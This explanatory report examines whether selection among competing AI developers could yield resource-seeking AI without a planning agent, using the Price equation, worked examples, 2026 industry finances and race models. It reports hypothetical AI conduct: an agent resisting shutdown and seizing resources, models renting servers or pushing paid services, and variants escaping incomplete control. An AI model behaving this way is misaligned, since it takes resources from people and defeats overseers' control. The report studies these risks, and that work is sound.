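# Could competition among AI developers produce resource-seeking AI without a goal-directed agent?

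## What exactly is being claimed?

In writing on AI risk, resource-seeking means behaving in ways that tend to gain computing capacity, money, energy or influence. The best-known argument that advanced AI will behave like this begins with a single system that has a goal and plans how to reach it. A less familiar argument begins with rivalry between the companies that build AI, and it runs roughly as follows:

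1. Developers, meaning the companies and other bodies that train AI models, compete for customers and investment, and they and their models differ from one another.
2. Success brings a developer more money, and money buys more compute, the computing capacity that training and running AI models requires.
3. Developers spend the money and compute on new models that resemble the ones that succeeded.
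4. Traits that attract money and compute therefore become more common from one generation to the next.
5. None of this needs anyone to plan the overall result, or any AI system with the general intelligence of a human being.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these parameters automatically. The model repeatedly attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training the largest models takes data centres full of specialised chips, so a developer that buys more computing power is also buying electricity and land. An AI agent is a model that someone has set up to take actions as well as answer questions. It may run code, send messages or spend money over many steps to finish a task.

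The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a theoretical threshold at which AI matches or surpasses human intelligence across all cognitive tasks. It summarizes a paper on AI that evolves by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who think the danger could arrive well before AGI. Their example is the rabies virus, which has virtually no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

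The numbered argument describes a form of selection in which people copy, fund or keep some variants more than others, so the traits of those variants spread. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, list the standard ingredients as variation, heredity and differential propagation. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) matches these to ordinary practice in AI development. Variation comes from new data mixes and new training objectives. Heredity occurs when developers start a new model from a saved copy of an old one, or reuse its data and design. Differential propagation occurs because scores on standard tests influence funding and deployment, so high-scoring models get more use and have more successors. This account is an interpretation of a simulation and not a measurement of the industry, but it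 is hard to dispute as a description of how developers work.

The fifth premise is only that no one has to aim at the combined outcome and no AI system has to aim at anything. Investors and executives still plan constantly, and many plan to acquire compute. People can even control the main influence on which AIs spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models current AIs that design their descendants while humans control the fitness function, the rule that allocates resources among them. Fitness here is the rate at which a variant is copied or expanded, which in practice mostly means the compute and money it attracts for its successors.

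### The standard route to resource-seeking

The older argument derives resource-seeking from an AI's own goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He argued that a robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. These needs could easily lead it to break into computers and rob banks.

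Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples include resource acquisition, self-preservation and better technology. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent acquires. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it has no better use for its effort.

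Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this into a formal model. Their agent considers every strategy open to it and picks the one whose final outcome has the highest utility, a number for how much the agent values that outcome. In simplified notation, let $F(R)$ be the set of strategies open to an agent with resources $R$. Extra resources add strategies and take none away, so if $R'$ includes everything in $R$, then $F(R')$ includes everything in $F(R)$, and

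$$\max_{s \in F(R')} U(s) \;\ge\; \max_{s \in F(R)} U(s).$$

An agent's best plan with more resources is at least as good as its best plan with fewer, and it is better whenever the ideal plan needs something the agent lacked. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will take available resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Their proof assumes an agent that compares outcomes and chooses the best one, so it does not cover systems that don't choose that way.

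In this report, a goal-directed agent is a system that represents an outcome and chooses actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. A commercial "AI agent" may or may not meet this definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a similar notion called agentic planning.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims that need separate support: that power would help agents reach their goals, and that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice the rest to one. The catastrophic version of the argument also requires agents to pursue enough power to disempower humanity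 permanently. Agents can pursue some power without pursuing that much, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, identifies the same gap by considering what an agent would have to give up to gain power. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. The case for expecting AI agents to seek power therefore has to include evidence about what they care about and what they would have to give up, though this doesn't prove that they will leave power alone. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) observed that language models, which learn largely by imitating human text, did not look like maximisers of any kind. It warned, however, that newer training methods, which reward correct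 answers to checkable problems, might push them back in that direction.

### Why selection does not need the disputed step

Thorstad disputes the inference from "resources would be useful to this agent" to "this agent will pursue them". The selection argument instead goes from "this variant obtained more resources" to "there will be more variants like it". That inference doesn't depend on what the variant wants, so an agent with scruples about robbing banks is not a counterexample.

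The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about business firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), long before anyone applied it to AI. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and although they may look far-sighted, they were lucky. Alchian argued that profitable firms survive in the same way, whether their profit came from reasoning or accident, and that they need only do better than their actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit.

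Pilgrim and colleagues have since produced the effect with language models. Their agents answered arithmetic questions in simulated markets. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so none could strategise. The populations still adapted to their markets, and the one charged for each token (a small unit of text) came to use fewer tokens.

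That last result shows that the selection argument must establish, in place of Thorstad's missing step, that resource-seeking brings in more money than thrift. Which traits spread depends on what brings in money, and thrift can do that as easily as resource-seeking. The argument also requires that successors reliably inherit the relevant trait. Thorstad's point about degree applies here too, because showing that a trait attracts somewhat more funding falls far short of showing that it would deprive humanity of what it needs.

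### Three claims under one name

People who say that competition will produce resource-seeking AI may mean any of three things.

The industry-level claim is that competition makes developers as a group gather ever more resources, whichever company is ahead. Suppose one company's coding model wins a large share of the market. The company uses the revenue to build a bigger data centre, two rivals borrow to build even bigger ones, and a year later all three are bidding for the same chips and power contracts. If the leader goes bankrupt, another company buys its chips and carries on.

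Competition among AI developers does not always increase the industry's demand for resources. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic model of AI growth and energy investment, includes a version in which two developers first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In that version, competition can make revenue grow more slowly as capability rises, which lowers the return on further expansion. A dominant developer with concentrated profits has a stronger incentive to add compute. Growth in the industry's demand for resources is therefore not by itself proof that competition caused it.

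The model-level claim is that competition makes the surviving AI models themselves behave in resource-seeking ways. For example, an AI agent might tend to rent extra servers whenever a job runs slowly and to recommend its developer's paid services. Customers accept this because the jobs get done. The developer earns more and trains its next model on records of those successful jobs. After a few generations the habit is stronger and nearly universal, although no engineer asked for it. Dan Hendrycks makes a version of this claim when he argues that evolution will favour selfish AI. The opposing view is that developers select models for being useful, as breeders select domestic animals, and so end up with compliant models. Drexler takes this position in *The Resource Frame* (2026) and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026).

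The claim about harm is that the resulting accumulation of resources works against human interests and is hard to stop. For example, data centres could outbid households and farms for electricity and water, while governments that have come to rely on the industry's taxes and services are unwilling to restrain it. According to the HUN-REN Centre's summary, AI systems and people depend on common resources, so an efficiently self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Partly aligned models, which do what the people they serve want to some degree, may not prevent this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection may favour AI that keeps performing some useful activities for people, but too few to prevent human decline as AI becomes more abundant.

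The industry-level claim can be true while the model-level and harm claims are both false. Suppose rivalry multiplies the industry's compute tenfold in a decade. Customers pay by the token, so developers compete to make models that finish each job with as little computation as possible, and no model rents, requests or recommends anything beyond its task. Power companies build new plants to meet the demand, a regulator caps water use, and people are better off on the whole. Similarly, a growing dairy industry can take over more land for pasture and feed while breeders produce more docile cows.

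Other combinations are possible. A model that pads its answers to sell more tokens is resource-seeking in a small way and may never be worse than a nuisance. Perfectly obedient models could also work inside an industry that crowds people out. This possibility is behind Andrew Critch's idea of "agent-agnostic processes", which continue much the same whichever agents carry out their steps. Evidence that AI spending is rising therefore bears directly on the industry-level claim but is of little use for judging how models behave. Finding that a model is obedient in a test does not settle the harm claim.

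### Resource-seeking without intent

The model-level claim holds only if something can seek a resource without wanting it. Alchian gives the example of a plant beside a building. He wrote that it grows toward the sunny side because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, not because the plant is aware that conditions are better there. The growth is still regular, it gains the plant a resource, and that gain explains why the growth continues. Behaviour of an AI model or a developer that meets these three conditions counts as resource-seeking, whether or not it follows a plan.

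Resource-seeking requires a tendency to gain resources that would recur in similar conditions, so a single windfall does not count. Using a lot of resources is not enough either. A badly designed model that wastes compute is expensive, and competition should work against it unless the waste somehow brings in more compute or money.

Intent matters when conditions change. A driver who knows where the petrol is will turn around on hearing that the stations have moved, but Alchian's travellers will not. When the petrol moves to another road, some stranded travellers there can start again and those on the old road run dry, so the pattern of traffic shifts although nobody has changed course. An AI population without goal-directed agents should respond in the same way, with some variants replacing others, and removing the reward for a habit would not make any existing model drop it.

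This also affects how hard the accumulation would be to stop. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking agents with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but is not trying to spread. A population under selection fits neither description. No member needs to resist control, but if controls miss a few variants, the next generation descends from those few. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems would have to be complete to be safe.

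## How can selection gather resources when no one plans the outcome?

Resistance to antibiotics spreads through populations of bacteria even though no bacterium aims at it. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's explanation of such changes to three conditions, and a population changes while all three hold. Individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents that contribute more than average to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity).

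Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural as well as genetic. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides faster. Selection can therefore occur among AI developers that aren't competing for a fixed supply of chips, as long as one grows faster than another.

Lewontin describes an experiment with molecules in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a strand of RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that started in equal quantity would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 40 minutes.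 Without the substance, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage. RNA molecules have no plans, and whether resistance spread depended entirely on what else was in the tube.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrected Lewontin's list by pointing out that only the trait has to be heritable, not reproductive success. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, average height rises in the next generation, even if tall individuals have lost their advantage by then. A habit of AI models could likewise spread during an investment boom that rewards it and still be common after the boom ends.

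Godfrey-Smith also accepts cases in which new variants arise by design and cases in which people choose the winners, so deliberate engineering does not put AI development outside the theory. But he adds that when variation is directed, selection may explain less of the result.

### How AI development meets the conditions

Variation is the easiest condition to demonstrate. Several companies sell models that differ in skill, price and style, and customers adapt them further. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects this variation to last because armies, companies and private users want different things from an AI agent.

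Heredity survives even when a developer trains a new model from scratch, without an old model's weights (its parameter values). Hendrycks points out that developers still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Godfrey-Smith's standard for heredity only requires parent and offspring to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. A company's new model meets that standard if it resembles the company's previous model more than it resembles other companies' previous models. If every developer adopted the same published methods and data, this difference would shrink, and selection among companies would have less effect.

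Some firms survive and grow more than others because they get more funding. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes markets as moving resources from some ways of making decisions to others. It quotes Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a business whose conduct happens to suit the market will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while others shrink unless they get outside support. In an example from Alchian, wages rise, and firms that already used little labour per machine have lower costs and survive more often. The average firm then uses less labour, even if no firm changes its workforce.

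Blume and Easley caution that the analogy with natural selection is convenient for describing flows of wealth but "simply opaque" about what corresponds to genetic transmission. The same caution applies to AI, because evidence that money flows unequally between developers supports the fitness condition but doesn't show what the next generation of models inherits.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions leave open how fast a trait changes and in which direction. An equation that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in 1970 separates the parts of the answer. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone, and it applies to companies as readily as to organisms. For AI developers over one period, the symbols are:

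- $i$ labels a developer.
- $q_i$ is developer $i$'s share of all compute at the start of the period, and $q_i'$ is its share at the end.
- $w_i = q_i'/q_i$ is its relative fitness. This equals the growth factor of its own compute divided by the growth factor of everyone's compute together, so a value above 1 means that the developer gained share.
- $z_i$ is the developer's value for some trait at the start, and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in that value by the end.
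- $\bar z = \sum_i q_i z_i$ is the average of the trait, with each developer weighted by its compute, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that average.

The Price equation is then

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

$\operatorname{E}$ is an average weighted by the starting shares $q_i$. $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance, which is positive when developers with more of the trait tend to gain share and negative when they tend to lose it. The change in the average trait equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, plus the average change during transmission, weighted toward lineages that grew. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

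The new average is $\sum_i q_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i)$, which equals $\sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i)$. Subtracting the old average leaves $\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i$, plus $\sum_i q_i w_i \Delta z_i$. The difference between the first two sums is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, because the average of $w$ is 1. The last sum is the transmission term.

Biologists usually give each individual equal weight, but Gardner notes that the weights can reflect size instead. Weighting developers by compute makes sense here because one with ten times the compute can train and run far more AI.

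The equation follows from definitions, so it cannot predict anything by itself. Its critics compare it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that the footballer's answer is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. For AI, the equation shows which two quantities someone would have to measure.

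### Three developers

Suppose each unit of compute earns enough in one period to buy one more unit. Three developers start with equal amounts of compute, and each follows a fixed policy. The first spends 20% of its earnings on more compute and pays out the rest, the second spends 50% and the third spends 80%. Their compute therefore grows by factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 each period.

| Reinvestment rate | Growth factor | Share at start | Share after 1 period | Share after 10 periods |
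|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 84.8% |

At the start the average reinvestment rate is 0.50. After one period the compute-weighted average is

$$\frac{1.2 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.5 + 1.8 \times 0.8}{1.2 + 1.5 + 1.8} = \frac{2.43}{4.5} = 0.54.$$

The Price equation gives the same answer. Nobody changed policy, so the transmission term is zero. Each growth factor is 1 plus the reinvestment rate, so the covariance of growth with the rate equals the variance of the rate, $(0.3^2 + 0^2 + 0.3^2)/3 = 0.06$. Dividing by the average growth factor, 1.5, converts growth to relative fitness and gives a rise of 0.04 in the average reinvestment rate.

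After ten periods, the third developer holds about 85% of the compute, the average reinvestment rate is 0.75, and total compute is about 140 times larger. If all three had reinvested at a rate of 0.5, the total would have grown about 58 times. The extra growth comes from the compounding effect of differences in their reinvestment rates. Each developer may plan its own spending carefully, but no one plans the rise in the average, which would be the same if the three had picked these rates at random.

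The process slows over time. By the tenth period the variance has fallen from 0.06 to about 0.015, because one developer owns nearly all the compute, and the average cannot pass 0.8 unless someone tries a higher rate. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) uses Price's definition to distinguish subset selection, which sorts among existing variants, from generative selection, in which copying also introduces new ones. The three developers show only subset selection, so the average could keep rising indefinitely only if new developers or new policies appeared.

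### Which way the covariance points

If investors instead distrust heavy spending and move their money to the thrifty developer, the one reinvesting 0.2 might grow by a factor of 1.8 and the one reinvesting 0.8 by only 1.2. The average reinvestment rate then falls from 0.5 to $(1.8 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.5 + 1.2 \times 0.8)/4.5 = 0.46$ after one period. Variation, heredity and the size of the fitness differences are unchanged, but the covariance between reinvestment and growth is now negative, so the trait declines.

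Total compute still grows about 140-fold in ten periods because the three growth factors are the same. The industry's compute can therefore grow rapidly whether selection favors or disfavors a resource-seeking trait.

It is risky to assume that selection favours whatever behaviour seems sensible. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms face uncertainty and the textbook policy is to maximise expected dividends, counting later payments for less. Firms that follow this policy almost surely fail in finite time, while some other policies give a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. The survivors attract investment, and if new entrants are varied enough, practically all the firms left after a long time are ones that did not maximise profits. Many economists had expected selection to favour firms that did.

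The covariance can also be zero when fitness differences are large. If customers prefer models that use a moderate amount of computation and drop those that use much less or much more, success does not rise or fall overall with the amount used. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological version, in which individuals of medium height do best and average height does not change.

Even a measured covariance needs careful reading, partly because traits can occur together, which Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe call confounded selection. Suppose customers pay for accuracy and the most accurate models also use the most computation. Computation then has a positive covariance with fitness even though no customer wants it, and the covariance could disappear as soon as a developer built an accurate model that used little computation.

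Luck can also produce long success. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair playing until the two players are tied. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If players passed the game on to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. Long success is therefore weak evidence of merit unless one knows how many started. Gardner excludes chance from the definition of selection by using expected fitness, averaged over the ways the future might have gone. Nobody can observe that average directly, and with only a few large developers, a single lucky product could produce a strong covariance in the record.

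### When transmission does the work

In the example, the transmission term was zero because no developer changed its policy, but real developers change theirs constantly. Suppose the original growth factors apply, but shareholders make every developer cut its reinvestment rate by 0.05 at the end of the period. Selection still adds 0.04, transmission subtracts 0.05, and the average reinvestment rate falls to 0.49.

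Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, showed that a trend alone isn't enough to tell whether selection favoured it. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five members of the previous generation. In one version, selection favoured simplicity because learners preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs. In another, selection was absent because learners chose teachers at random, but they forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, selection worked against simplicity because learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, but they forgot so much that their own songs still came out simpler. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical.

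In genetics, Nettle explains, biologists can usually ignore the transmission term, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. People, however, change what they learn in consistent directions, often on purpose. AI development combines faithful copying with deliberate change, since a computer can copy a model's weights without error, but developers then retrain the copy to make it different. If models came to use more compute every year, the whole reason might be that engineers wanted them to. Engineers can also remove a habit they dislike from each new model faster than the market spreads it.

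The outcome also depends on which successful individuals pass on their traits. Godfrey-Smith gives an example with six individuals, three of height 1 and three of height 2. Tall individuals have more offspring on average, and taller parents have taller offspring on average. Yet the average height of the next generation is unchanged, because one very fertile tall individual has seven children, three of them short, while the other tall individuals have only tall children. In Price's terms, a transmission effect of −0.25 cancels a selection effect of +0.25. The AI equivalent would be a best-selling model whose developer has the money to redesign its successor completely, while less successful developers keep patching their old models.

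Alchian regarded imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation complicates measuring selection. Suppose the first developer sees the third doing well and adopts its reinvestment rate of 0.8 at the end of the first period. The average then rises from 0.50 to 0.70. An analyst who follows companies attributes 0.04 of the rise to selection and 0.16 to transmission, because one company changed its policy. An analyst who follows policies attributes all 0.20 to selection, because the 0.8 policy gained a user and the 0.2 policy lost its only one. Both analyses are correct, so any claim about how strong selection is among AI developers has to specify what is being selected.

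### From company policy to AI models

Companies decide whether to reinvest their earnings, so the three-developer example concerns the industry-level claim. It does not depend on how any AI model behaves, and would hold even if all three companies ran the same perfectly obedient model.

Competition can favor developers that seek more compute even as the industry's models waste less of it. Suppose the same three developers have models that differ in waste, the fraction of computation a model uses beyond what its task needs. Waste is 0.3 at the first developer, 0.2 at the second and 0.1 at the third. With the original growth factors, the compute-weighted average waste falls from 0.20 to about 0.19 after one period and to about 0.12 after ten. Over the same ten periods, the industry's reinvestment rate rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

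For selection to make the models resource-seeking, four further conditions would have to hold. Models would have to differ in how much they tend to gain compute, money or influence. That tendency would have to bring in resources for the model's successors, rather than just being present in models that sell well for other reasons. The successors would have to inherit it through reused weights, training data or methods. And developers would have to not train it out as fast as it spread. The second condition again concerns the sign of the covariance, this time for a trait of models.

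Hendrycks argues that the covariance between seeking resources and spreading is positive. He reasons that an agent that gains influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, so people will adopt it more widely. But he also lists accuracy, efficiency and usefulness among the traits that help a model spread, and efficiency can conflict directly with seeking more compute. He gives a reason why the covariance might be positive but does not measure it, and the model-level claim depends on that measurement.

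Selection on models can also operate at two levels at once, because a company usually has several candidate models and gives some of them more successors than others. Gardner describes how biologists split a covariance between groups and within them. If $g$ labels a developer, $\bar w_g$ and $\bar z_g$ are the average fitness and average trait of its models, and $\operatorname{Cov}_g$ is the covariance among the models of that one developer, then

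$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) = \operatorname{Cov}(\bar w_g, \bar z_g) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_g(w, z)\big].$$

The two parts can have opposite signs. Lewontin describes a variant particle in the cells of the fungus *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particle inside a cell, although cells containing only the variant die. Something similar could happen in AI development if engineers chose models by test scores and ignored running costs, so that wasteful models won inside each company, while customers moved to the companies whose models wasted least. In the last example, competition between companies lowered average waste by about 0.013 in the first period. If selection inside the companies raised it by 0.02, average waste would still rise.

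Fitness can also depend on things other than the market. In Harris's model, for instance, the people who allocate compute could base their decisions on sales, test results or how safe an AI appears to be. The same trait could have a different covariance with fitness under each criterion, just as the resistant RNA had an advantage only in a tube that contained the interfering substance.

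## Do money and compute follow the developers that win?

In the three-developer example, developers earned enough from their compute to buy more. The leading real developers have bought compute faster than their earnings could pay for it, so it is less clear that they get more compute because they succeed.

The industry as a whole is growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Each quarter's sales add about 2.5 times as much computing power as sales a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023.

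The largest cloud companies pay for much of this. Their capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it on course to pass $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings. But Epoch AI estimated in May that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so industry totals can't show whether compute goes to the developers that win.

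### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, around when You and Bye suggest AI coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

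The money for compute came before most of that revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It could not have paid for this from profits. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, its own optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

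Lenders supplied nearly all of the money. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Investors agreed to much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

Anthropic also rented compute from a rival, Elon Musk's xAI, which had built the Colossus data centres to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to the blog Clawdbytes (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

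The successor, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, arrived in November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. The last link in the loop, from financed compute to the next model, is the weakest. The leased racks arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so much of the compute that the lenders financed had probably not been installed when Anthropic trained Fable 5.2. Spending on compute also pays for serving customers, which doesn't directly improve the next model.

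### What customers and lenders reward

Customers have shifted quickly between developers. Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from about 30% at the start of 2026 to about 62% by the end of July. If revenue stands in for compute, Anthropic's relative fitness in the Price equation was about 2 over those seven months. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. This inflates Anthropic's share at both dates but can hardly explain the doubling. Compute has shifted toward Anthropic more slowly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

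Having more compute did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue. Anthropic overtook it even though, by Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute in 2025. xAI is a clearer case of compute not guaranteeing revenue. Its Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, but You and Bye put its annualised revenue before SpaceX acquired it at under $1 billion.

General model quality also doesn't explain which developer earns the most. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) reports ratings based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Anthropic's eight-point lead over xAI means that voters prefer its answer about 51% of the time. Yet Anthropic's revenue was many times larger than xAI's because companies wanted its coding tools. Better performance raises revenue mostly when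 it is at jobs customers will pay for.

OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how expectations of future success can sustain a developer that is losing money. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), relays reports that revenue reached $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, while the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI thus lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the rebound to demand for its newer models and business products. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly equal to a full year of revenue at September's rate.

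Investors' expectations can also be wrong. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month earlier (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which will make them depend on the expectations of many more investors.

Lenders also rely on reputation, though often that of a company other than the borrower. Broadcom, which supplies the chips that Anthropic leases, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed portion 8.5%. Epoch AI points out that this gap overstates the guarantee's value, because the unguaranteed lenders are also last in line for repayment. Google gave similar backing to the data centres. It competes with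 Anthropic in AI models but also sells it chips, so it gains from Anthropic's expansion as well as its own.

Money and compute seem to follow winners, but lenders and investors reward expected revenue, and a developer can win their support years before it makes a profit. If these funders became pessimistic, they could cut off a developer's compute while its customers were still happy.

### Why developers hurry

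Race models are attempts to explain why a developer would take such risks instead of waiting. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its own $s$. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

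Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely, at an expected cost of $\varepsilon/n$. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

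$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at $s = 1$ if the formula gives a higher number. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls by half, it is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

With two teams and the same starting values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. Weak teams, or leaders with a rival close behind, then know they need to take risks.

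The teams in this model have no money or compute to allocate. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), adds scarce resources that each firm divides between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

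The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI but still race. Asked why, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced.

An example much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Two developers could each build AGI, with a 50% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. Building it safely is worth 100 to the builder and nothing to the other. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives one developer's expected payoff when a catastrophe is worth −80 to each of them, and when it is worth −120.

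| Developer | Rival | Payoff if catastrophe costs 80 | Payoff if catastrophe costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | −15 | −35 |
| Stays out | Races | −40 | −60 |
| Races | Stays out | +10 | −10 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 |

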